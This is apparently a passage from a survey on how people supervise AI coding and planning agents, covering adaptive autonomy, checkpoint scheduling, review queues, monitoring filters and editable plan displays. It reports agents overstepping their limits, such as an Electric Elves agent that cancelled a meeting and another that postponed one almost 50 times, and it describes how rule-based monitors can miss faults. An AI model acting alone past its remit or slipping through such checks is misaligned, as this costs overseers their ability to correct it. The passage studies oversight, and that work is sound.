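People's choices in that experiment also depended strongly on their personality. Highly extraverted participants chose the level at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose the level that required their consent. The correlation comes from one experiment, but it suggests that the level a supervisor chooses may reflect their temperament as much as the risk of the task.

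*Teaming with Technology*, a review of research on adaptive automation, favours letting the software change the level of automation while the user can see the change and quickly override it. Visibility matters because a supervisor has to notice a change before she can reverse it. The review concludes that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. It also reports that people trust these systems more when the level follows events or the operator's state, and that changes based on performance can damage trust if they are opaque or badly timed.

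### Setting the level through the instruction

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a design called Playbook, in which the supervisor sets the level of autonomy when she gives an instruction. The name comes from team sports, where a captain calls a play that the players already know and they work out their own movements. In the software, a play is a template for a task and its parts. The supervisor can call it by name and leave the rest to the automation, or specify as many details as she likes.

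The web-shop developer might have a play called "add a feature", which covers the data format, the server code, the page and the tests. When she has time, she could choose the format and write the test data herself. Before a deadline, she could call the play with only one condition, that no agent may touch customer records. The agents decide whatever she leaves open, so she sets their autonomy without having to pick a number on a scale.

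Someone has to write a play before anyone can use it, which moves part of the work to a quieter time. Language-model agents accept instructions without such a template. This saves the work of writing one, but the developer no longer has a play to show her which details she left open. If she only types "add a feature", she has to guess which decisions the agents will make for her.

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues reported in 2005 that this kind of flexible delegation improved performance when people supervised several simulated robots. Ruff and Calhoun describe a later Air Force design that let operators move between steering a drone by hand and calling plays by voice. As an intermediate control, operators could bend a line on the map to show the path ahead. Drawing a path usually took less than a minute, and Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this could reduce the attention needed to fly it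 by 90%, but they calculated this figure from hypothetical flying times. Nineteen drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration gave encouraging ratings and comments, but these don't show that people would supervise better with the design.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

A play settles decisions in advance, but agents also face decisions that nobody foresaw, and the supervisor may not be available when an agent asks. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) using Electric Elves, a system that helped run their research group at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had an agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

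The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the other researchers sat in the meeting room. The team then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, but the rule did not include the nuisance to everyone else.

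Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking the human and acting alone with a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes for an answer and then acts alone. A strategy can also include a step, D, that changes the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time for a decision. For example, the agent Friday could postpone a meeting once, by fifteen minutes, and keep trying to reach its user.

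To compare strategies, they calculate the expected value of each. A decision made at time *t* is worth its expected quality, *Q(t)*, minus the cost of having waited for it, *W(t)*. For a strategy in which the agent asks the human, waits until time *T* and then acts alone, the expected value is:

EV = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here *p(t)* is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, and the subscripts H and A mark the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions. The first part covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

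Suppose the backend agent needs to know which date format to use. The developer's decision is worth 10 points, and the agent's guess is worth 6 because the agent is wrong more often. Each minute of waiting loses half a point because the other two agents are idle. The developer has a 60% chance of answering after 2 minutes. Otherwise she is in a meeting and answers after an hour. The backend agent can arrange other work for the other two, which deducts 3 points but stops the loss from waiting.

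| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act alone | 6.0 |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | −2.6 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, then act alone | 6.8 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, then rearrange the work and keep waiting | 7.2 |

Asking without a limit is the worst strategy here, even though the developer makes the best decisions. If the agent's own guess were worth 9 points, the agent should act alone.

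Electric Elves chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. The group used the system for over six months, and it made many thousands of decisions about autonomy in that time. Scerri and colleagues judged these consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system. Some users still wanted a say in when control passed to them, so the researchers let users forbid or require particular actions, and the system set the level of autonomy within those limits.

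The calculation depends on estimating well how soon the human will answer, which is harder when several agents need the same person. Suppose the web shop's three agents each ask a question at the same moment, each with a five-minute limit, and each answer takes the developer three minutes. She answers the first in time. At minute five, while she is still working on the second, the other two agents act alone. Their autonomy has risen because she is busy, regardless of what they asked. To avoid this, each agent would need access to the others' questions, or the orchestrator would have to manage a single queue.

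### What experienced users of one agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people set autonomy in everyday work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

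Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

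These figures make it hard to tell whether experienced users supervise better or only less. A user who reviews each action before it runs can correct the agent by refusing, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, interrupting is the main way to correct the agent while it works. Her interruption rate could therefore rise even if she made fewer corrections overall. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. The published rates are averages over many users, so they don't show that the users who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt.

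Not all interruptions are a sign of careful watching. In 32% of cases, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that they were following the work. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice that an agent has stalled without understanding anything it has written.

Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company treats this fall as a sign of progress, although elsewhere it treats more interruptions as a sign of active supervision. Both readings may be right, since the measures and the users differ, but neither count is a measure of how well people supervise. To assess that, researchers would have to know which faults were there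 to catch and how many of them the users caught. Claude also did the classifying in much of the study, including judging success and the reasons for stopping.

Experienced users interrupt more often, so they have not simply stopped watching. The figures also show that their supervision became more selective. It is still unknown whether they choose the right moments, and coding is a favourable case because people can test the result. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

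### A limit that no signal can raise

Since every signal can misfire, some researchers would keep a person involved whatever the signals indicate. The position paper *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou et al., 2025) argues that autonomous agents are still too unreliable, opaque and poor at understanding what people want. It proposes judging progress by how well agents work with people instead of by how independent they become. Applied to adaptive autonomy, this means that the level may rise and fall, but never rise so far that the human is no longer involved.

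Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo made an earlier, conditional argument for a cap in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007), recommending no more than a moderate level of automation for decisions unless the automation is highly reliable. The example of the mismatched dates shows why a cap might be needed. The agents are confident, each action looks reversible and the developer seems to be coping, so a rule based on those signals would not involve her.

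Anthropic replies that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction and might not make anyone safer. It would prefer rules based on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in light rules, but its objection is a good one. A developer who can't read everything that four agents write can't properly judge everything they submit for approval either. If a cap sends her more requests than she can consider, she will remain formally in charge but make worse decisions.

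This reply works against a cap on every action, but much less well against a cap on particular kinds of action. Users of Electric Elves could forbid specific actions and leave the rest to Friday. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from business customers and other developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, asking a person about every irreversible action would mean about eight requests per thousand actions, which seems manageable. However, Claude assessed each action in isolation to produce that estimate. In a group of agents, the cap would also have to cover actions that become hard to undo once other agents build on them, and a classifier that looks at one action at a time is unlikely to recognise those.

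## When an agent should stop for a check

An agent that asks a person about every irreversible action still does most of its work unchecked, so someone has to decide when else it should stop for the supervisor to look. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for a single decision. Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had debated. His example was LookOut, a program that analysed the email a user had open and could create a calendar appointment from it.

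LookOut estimated the probability, *p*, that the user wanted an appointment. It could then create one, ask the user, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not, and its expected value weights the two by their probabilities:

EU = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The program chooses the option with the highest expected value. The same rule could guide the web shop's frontend agent when it suspects that the developer would like saved searches sorted by date. Suppose the values are as follows:

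| Option | If she wants it | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sort them | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these values, the agent should do nothing if *p* is below 25%, ask if *p* is between 25% and 75%, and sort the searches if *p* is above 75%. If the developer is busy and a question disrupts her more, so that both values for asking fall by 0.1, the agent should ask only if *p* is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two thresholds directly.

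The rule works less well for a chain of steps. Suppose an agent has ten steps to do and is 90% sure of each. It is above the 75% threshold every time, so it never asks, but the chance that all ten steps are right is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An early mistake can also spoil later steps, so it does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. The value of checking after step five depends on whether there is another check after step six, so the checks have to be planned together.

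### A model of checkpoints

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In most tasks, people could check the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this.

Participants usually began by checking whether the final screen matched what they had asked for. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work from that point. Of 40 trials, 35 got as far as diagnosis and 33 as far as correction.

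The model places checkpoints so that this cycle takes as little time as possible on average. Suppose the supervisor has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the whole task from there is:

T[i,j] = c(j) + P(i,j) × V(j) + Σ F(i,m) × [D(i+1 to m) + f(m) + R(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, since any of them could be the first to go wrong. The terms are:

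- c(j) is the time the supervisor takes to confirm whether the work up to step *j* is right.
- P(i,j) is the probability that every step from *i*+1 to *j* is right, which is the product of their individual probabilities.
- V(j) is the expected time still needed after she has verified step *j*, if she picks the best next checkpoint. In symbols, it is the smallest value of T[j,k] over all later steps *k*.
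- F(i,m) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one, so all the steps between *i* and *m* are right and *m* is not.
- D(i+1 to m) is the time she spends inspecting each step until she finds the error.
- f(m) is the time she takes to explain the correction.
- R(m to j) is the time the agent needs to redo the work from step *m* to step *j*.
- V(m−1) is the expected time needed from the last good step, because the repaired work still has to pass a check and may be wrong again.

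The formula leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction time f(m) when they compute the schedule, because someone has to correct every error wherever the checkpoints are.

A program finds the best schedule by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end. Once the supervisor has verified the second-to-last step, the only possible checkpoint is at the end, so the program computes that cost first. It then moves back one step at a time and compares every possible next checkpoint, using the costs it already has for later starting points. If the first step after *i* is wrong, the supervisor returns to *i*, so V(i) appears on both sides of the equation.

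### Two steps, then five

A two-step task shows how the schedule depends on reliability. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, and each confirmation, inspection and rerun takes one unit of time. If only the last step remains, the developer confirms it. With probability 0.2 it is wrong, so she inspects it, the agent reruns it and she has to confirm it again:

V = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V), which gives V = 1.75

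If she checks after each step, she goes through this twice, which takes 3.5 units on average. If she checks only at the end, the expected time E is:

E = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), which gives E = 2.95

The 0.2 is the probability that step 1 is wrong, which requires one inspection, two reruns and a fresh start. The 0.16 is the probability that step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong, which requires two inspections and one rerun and leaves her with only the last step to verify.

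| Success per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The second check saves enough wasted work to be worthwhile at 50%, but at 80% it usually finds nothing and costs more than it saves. The two policies cost the same at about 62%. These figures assume that the developer keeps to one policy even after an error. The full formula lets her switch to the better one, which reduces the cost of the worse option to 3.39 at 80% and 8.25 at 50%, but the same policy still has the lower cost in each case.

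The five-step example in *When Should Users Check?* gives the steps success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, again with every time set to 1. Working backwards through the formula gives these results:

| Last verified step | Best next checkpoint | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
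| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The supervisor should therefore check after step 2 and again at the end. This takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 if she checks every step and 9.68 if she checks only at the end. The first check is early because the two least reliable steps are also early. If it shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check moves to just after step 3.

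### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who monitored a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints instead of 265, a 13.54% reduction. Times fell by 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

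Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Every trial in this comparison contained a planted error, although each participant also did one error-free trial outside it. At the success rates the researchers assigned to the model, roughly a third of runs would contain no error, and an intermediate check in those runs only adds time, so the real time saved would probably be smaller. However, if every step is equally reliable, the first error is more likely to come early than late, which favours intermediate checks.

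The measure also matters for someone supervising several agents. In the study, the agent was working about 78% of the time, and a supervisor could do something else during that time. Confirmation took 13% of the time and diagnosis 9%. Intermediate checks reduced the time spent redoing work by 22% and diagnosis time by 17%, but increased confirmation time. Since diagnosis averaged only 22 seconds per task, the checks may have saved little of the supervisor's attention, or even used more of it. Each confirmation was 38% shorter, however, because people had fewer recent steps to think about.

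The experiment compared the model only with checking at the end. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues also compared it with randomly placed checkpoints, which did nearly as well when the number of checkpoints was right. The number of checks therefore seems to matter more than their exact positions in tasks whose steps are about equally reliable.

### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, a result is either clearly right or clearly wrong. In the first study, however, one agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections, and people struggled to decide whether this was an error. The web-shop developer would have the same trouble with a page layout that works but isn't what she had in mind. A checkpoint would let her say what she wants, but the formula doesn't include that benefit.

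The model also assumes that an agent never repairs its own mistakes. Some participants overlooked the original error in the cooking game because they expected the agent to correct itself. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes several ways to build in self-correction. The software around an agent can remind it to check recent changes, reopen the work when the agent tries to finish, or have a separate model review the result in a fresh context. If these methods work, the formula overestimates the loss from waiting and leads to too many human checks. But the errors that remain may also be harder for a person to spot.

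A more serious problem is that the model treats every approved step as correct. Suppose the developer checks the backend agent's work after the mismatched dates have appeared. The server code runs and the dates look sensible, so she approves the work. When the page later breaks, a developer following the model would search only the steps after that checkpoint and miss the fault, which came before it.

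*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a person with limited time questions a language model and checks its answers. In its mathematical guarantees, adding checks makes a wrong claim less likely to pass, but also makes a right one less likely to pass, because the person can make a mistake at each check. Several small checks can still do better than one check of the whole claim if each is easy enough. The shorter confirmations in the experiment are encouraging in this respect, but faster confirmations aren't necessarily more accurate.

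Finally, the model covers only time, and it applies only when the agent can redo a step. If the agent has emailed a broken link to every customer, a check afterwards comes too late. The check has to come just before an action like this, and how often to check no longer depends on how long the work takes to rerun. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and always catches the error, and the agent gets this action wrong once in 1,000 times. The check is worthwhile if the error would take more than 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) to put right, and many irreversible errors would take far longer.

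Horvitz's rule leads to the same conclusion. If the frontend agent wanted to delete old searches instead of sorting them, an unwanted action might be worth −1 instead of 0. The agent would then need to be 89% sure that the user wanted the action before acting without asking, up from 75%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears.

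### What higher reliability changes

Zhou and colleagues justify frequent checks by citing benchmarks on which agents completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks, but those results come from older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which agents built on a newer OpenAI model extracted prices, calculated costs and chose suppliers without a mistake in 1,920 steps. These steps were short, well defined and involved no tools, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably an agent can operate a computer for half an hour. But it does show that an estimate of 90% reliability per step is too pessimistic for some kinds of work.

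The model schedules far fewer checks as the agent's reliability rises. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it places a checkpoint after nearly every step when the agent is right 70% of the time or less. The number of checkpoints falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end is best. An agent that reliable would complete about 85% of such tasks without help.

Longer tasks bring the checkpoints back. At 99% per step, an agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. When errors are rare and all steps are alike, the best number of steps between checks is roughly:

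gap ≈ √(2c / (q × (d + r)))

Here *q* is the probability that a step is wrong, and *c*, *d* and *r* are the times to confirm the work, inspect one step and redo one step. In the image-editing simulation these times were 10, 3 and 10 seconds, so the gap between checks is about 12 steps at 99% reliability and 39 steps at 99.9%. Because of the square root, a tenfold fall in the error rate makes the gap only about three times as long. If people then give the more reliable agents tasks ten times as long, each task will need more checks than before.

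Some steps can also be less reliable than the average suggests. When Zhou and colleagues made four consecutive steps in the middle of a task less reliable than the rest, the model concentrated its checks there. In the web shop, the steps where two agents' work first has to fit together are probably less reliable, even if each agent is reliable by itself.

### Several agents and one queue

The checkpoint model assumes one agent and a supervisor who is always free. With several agents, an agent that requests a check may sit idle until the supervisor is available. If a 10-second confirmation comes after a 30-second wait, each check delays the work by 40 seconds instead of 10, and the best gap between checks doubles. Each agent should therefore stop less often when the supervisor is busier, which leaves her more unchecked work to review at each stop.

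Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to study human review of AI output. If tasks arrive at random, the average wait before a reviewer starts on one is:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *m* is her average time per task, and *v* measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). The first factor is 1 when she is busy half the time, 2.3 at 70% and 9 at 90%. This helps explain why operators in the fan-out studies did worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

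Because of the second factor, unpredictable work makes the queue longer even if the average task is short. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to review, but errors missed in review sometimes require long repairs, which bring the average to 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, AI still raises the typical wait from 33 to 42 minutes. AI shortens the wait in this example only when tasks arrive more often than about three every four hours. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real workplace.

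Bartolucci and Vivo also work out which outputs a reviewer should look at when her time is scarce. She should review an output only if the probability that it contains an error is higher than:

π* = θ/(κK)

Here θ is the value of her time, which rises as the queue grows, κ is how quickly reviewing removes errors, and K is the harm from an error that gets through. In one example, risky outputs become more common, the queue grows and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then lets through many outputs that she would have checked on a quieter day, even though more outputs are now wrong. By the model's measure this is still the best use of her time, but people's habits can weaken their checks further.

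*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the load on reviewers instead. An organisation would cap the amount of review per person, and if requests exceeded the cap, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This gives up some of the speed gained from the extra agents, but it prevents an unplanned drop in the quality of review.

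### Which question to answer first

Agents also stop because they lack information, and Wang and colleagues study how several of them should share one person's attention. In their model, an agent can search existing records for the missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time, so every question delays the others. The strategies in Electric Elves handled each agent's question separately.

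An agent that has other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one that has none, because it can do that work while it waits for the reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time from it. The agent should also be able to keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one worked case, giving an agent one unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often may therefore be using the person's attention well.

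The questions also can't be ranked independently of one another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer alone. Task B is less urgent, with a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, but only the person can answer its question. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find the answer alone, leaving her free to help C. A new question can thus reverse the order of two already waiting, so the priority labels that agents give their own questions can't always be right.

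One method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, then adds up these delays to decide who should ask, search or work. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was also 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, one of which was always to ask. Compared with a version that ignored the delays between tasks, it saved 12.1% with 48 tasks but only 2.3% with four, so a developer with three coding agents would hardly notice the difference.

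Wang and colleagues then tried the method with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was costly, the method saved 11% over the version that ignored delays, but it saved almost nothing when the person was always available. The results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks in each condition. The model also assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so it can't show when the backend agent should choose a date format and risk having to change it.

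### Letting a filter decide

A schedule places checks where errors are likely on average, while a filter monitors what the agents actually do and calls for a review when something looks wrong. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists a similar role for the orchestrator, which could request human review when costs mount or the group behaves unusually, in addition to the reviews that fixed rules or individual agents trigger.

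*Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, tests a filter of this kind. Its system, SupervisorAgent, is a software agent and involves no human supervisor. The filter uses simple rules instead of a language model, so it can check every interaction with little computation. It looks for an explicit error, an agent repeating itself (such as paging through a website instead of searching it), or a tool result that is too long. A language model reviews the situation only if the filter finds one of these. The model can let the agent continue, give it a hint, replace the tool result with a corrected or shorter version, or have another agent verify the facts.

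On GAIA, a set of test questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, SupervisorAgent reduced the average number of tokens per task by 29.68%, from about 528,000 to 371,000, including the tokens it used itself. The success rate stayed at 50.9%. Shortening long tool results contributed most to the saving, which fell to 16% without it. Without error correction, the success rate fell to 47.9%. The reviews added up to a minute and a half per task.

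These results are about saving computation and don't show whether such a filter would save a person's time or catch the errors she cares about. The filter might shorten her queue if a language model dealt with the routine requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a similar division, in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain. It also recommends adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch, and the same test would work for a filter.

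The mismatched dates would probably pass SupervisorAgent's filter. No agent reports an error, repeats itself or produces an unusually long result, and every test passes. A scheduled checkpoint before the tests are written could help the developer find the fault if she compares the two agents' date formats instead of approving each agent's work separately.

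## Turning a goal into a plan the supervisor can read and change

The supervisor needs something to check the agents' work against. The web-shop developer's request for saved searches doesn't specify the date format, who may see a search or how long the shop keeps it. The orchestrator has to decide these details, and if it writes them down as a plan, the developer can correct a misunderstanding before three agents build on it. She can do this only if the plan is short enough to read, precise enough to judge the work by, and easy to change without damaging the parts that are right.

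### Goals and tasks

In *OrchVis*, Zhou (2025) proposes a display that separates goals from tasks. A goal is a state the user wants, described by conditions that should hold. A task is a sequence of actions that might bring it about. For example, having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400 is a goal, while searching for flights, applying a coupon and checking out are tasks.

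Agents can complete every task and still miss the goal, as when the coupon only brings the fare down to $430. In the web shop, all three sub-agents finish their tasks and every test passes, so a progress bar that counted tasks would reach 100% even though the page was broken. A display that tracked the goal could show the failure if someone had described the goal well enough to test it.

Zhou, who also led the study of checkpoints, builds OrchVis on three design goals. First, an orchestrator should summarise the sub-agents' details so that the human can work at a strategic level. Second, the user and the agents should agree on the goals before work starts, and after that the display should mainly show whether each goal has been met. Third, a diagram should show how the agents depend on one another and where they conflict, because long text makes a plan hard to revise.

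Because people in the checkpoint study usually looked at the outcome first, OrchVis hides a goal's steps once the goal has been met. This saves a lot of reading, but it also hides any fault that the goal's conditions don't cover.

### How OrchVis plans a trip

The user describes a trip to San Francisco in ordinary language, and the orchestrator proposes a hierarchy of goals with the flight, the hotel and the itinerary at the top. OrchVis shows only these three goals at first. The user can expand them and edit their wording, constraints and subgoals before any agent starts work.

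Behind the display, a component called the goal parser turns the text into a graph. It gives a language model a few worked examples and restricts the model's output to a fixed grammar, so that software can process it. The graph records whether goals follow one another, run in parallel or depend on a condition. Each goal also gets success conditions that a program can check. For the flight, these might be the right route and day, a price under $400 and a landing early enough for the evening's plans.

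Once the user confirms the goals, the orchestrator works out the tasks and assigns them to sub-agents. It compares each task's requirements with a table of every sub-agent's tools, supported inputs and outputs, and past performance. This stage stays hidden unless the user opens it.

While the sub-agents work, a verifier compares their results with the success conditions, and the display shows progress goal by goal. In Zhou's example, the outbound flight conflicts with an evening show. OrchVis highlights both and opens a panel that shows the goals in an upper layer and the tasks and tool calls behind them in a lower one, so the user can trace the conflict to the sub-agents involved. The panel also lists possible repairs, with the predicted effect of each on progress, risk and cost. If the user accepts one, OrchVis updates the plan and continues. Otherwise, a language model suggests other ways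 to replan that part of the trip.

In the meantime, the orchestrator pauses only the branches of the plan that the conflict affects, so the hotel search could carry on. This is a simple form of system-set autonomy, because a failed check stops some agents and lets the others continue. It also means that fewer agents have to wait for a busy supervisor. But the orchestrator can pause the right branches only if the plan graph has the right arrows. If the developer's plan had no arrow from the server code to the tests, the test-writing agent would carry on with the wrong date format during the pause.

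Zhou presents OrchVis as a combination of transparent visualisation and adaptive autonomy, but describes the visualisation in much more detail. The summary of repairs is supposed to help users set the level of autonomy they want, but the paper doesn't explain which levels they can choose or when they might change them. It reports no user study or benchmark and leaves both to future work. Its claims about better oversight therefore rest on earlier research and the plausibility of the design.

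### A score that can hide a failure

The verifier distinguishes hard constraints, which a result must meet, from soft ones, which are preferences. It gives each subgoal a score:

S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints)

The weight λ determines how much preferences count. Zhou gives no value for it. Suppose that λ is 0.5, and that the flight has the four hard constraints above and two soft ones, an aisle seat and no stopover:

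| Flight | Hard constraints met | Soft constraints met | Score | All hard constraints met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, aisle seat, $450 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1.25 | No |
| One stop, middle seat, $380 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Direct, middle seat, $450 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1.00 | No |

The highest-scoring flight is one the user can't afford, and the only acceptable flight ties with another that is too expensive. A smaller λ would prevent this here, but no fixed value works for every number of hard constraints. Missing one of *n* hard constraints lowers the score by 1/*n*, while meeting all the soft ones raises it by λ. To keep preferences from ever outweighing a requirement, λ must be less than 1/*n*, which is 0.25 for four hard constraints and 0.1 for ten.

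OrchVis therefore needs the pass/fail flag that its verifier also reports. The flag should determine whether a result is acceptable, and the score should only rank results that have passed. If the display showed only the score, a supervisor with little time would probably pick the highest-scoring result.

The flag can only catch faults that its conditions test for. If the developer's condition for saved searches is that all tests pass, the mismatched dates would pass too, and OrchVis would hide the steps that might have made her suspicious. The verifier would catch the fault if the condition were that a search saved on the real page must reopen with the same dates. Neither condition would catch an agent that leaked customer records, so the developer would need to add a hard constraint against leaks.

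### When the goals themselves conflict

The flight and the show could conflict for two reasons. The flight agent may have picked a late flight when an earlier one cost the same, in which case the orchestrator can have it choose again. Or no flight under $400 may arrive in time, and only the traveller can decide whether to spend more or miss the show. The mismatched dates are a conflict between tasks, because a common format would not conflict with anything the developer wants. The OrchVis paper does not separate the two cases, but doing so would spare the supervisor questions that don't need her judgement.

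*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more exact way to handle goals that can't all be met. A planning algorithm looks for minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together, although a plan exists if any one of them is dropped. It also finds minimal correction sets, which are groups of goals the user could give up to make the rest achievable, with no goal given up unnecessarily. In the paper's example, parents want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so those two goals form a minimal unsolvable subset. Either one is a correction set by itself, because giving it up leaves the other achievable along with shopping.

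The choice is harder when there are several conflicts. Suppose the developer wants the shop to keep saved searches for a year, delete customer data after 30 days for privacy, and launch on Friday. The deletion rule conflicts with keeping searches for a year, and also with the Friday launch, because automatic deletion would take two weeks to build. She can resolve both conflicts by dropping either the deletion rule or both of the other goals. A system that put the smallest repair first would recommend dropping the deletion rule, which may be the one goal she isn't free to drop. Such an analysis can identify her options, but she still has to decide which goals matter most.

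In this system, language models only translate between the user's questions and the algorithm, so the user can ask how to find time for dinner and learn that they would have to skip the match. The algorithm needs a formal description of every possible action, which a software project rarely has. The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals. In OrchVis, a language model suggests the repairs without needing such a description, but its list of repairs isn't guaranteed to include every option.

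### Four ways to change a plan

A supervisor who disagrees with a plan has to be able to change it. Some systems show the plan as a list of sentences. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user can edit these steps and must accept them before work starts. A list is easy to edit but doesn't show which steps use another step's output. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that instead shows the plan as an editable graph next to a chat. Each node lists a task and its agent, inputs, outputs and status.

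They classify changes to a plan by mode, scope and level. The mode is either written feedback, which a language model interprets, or direct editing of the graph. The scope is the whole plan or a selected part. The level is low for a single change, such as adding an arrow, and high for a change that combines several, such as splitting one task into two. (This has nothing to do with levels of autonomy.) The web-shop developer could use the four main combinations like this:

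| Type of change | Example | Who works out the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the whole plan | "Agree on a data format before anyone writes code" | The language model, for every task |
| Feedback on a selected part | Selects the tests and writes "use dates from the real server" | The language model, for the selected part |
| Single edit | Draws an arrow from the server code to the tests | The developer |
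| Merge or split | Splits "write tests" into tests for the server and tests for the page | The developer, or the language model if she asks |

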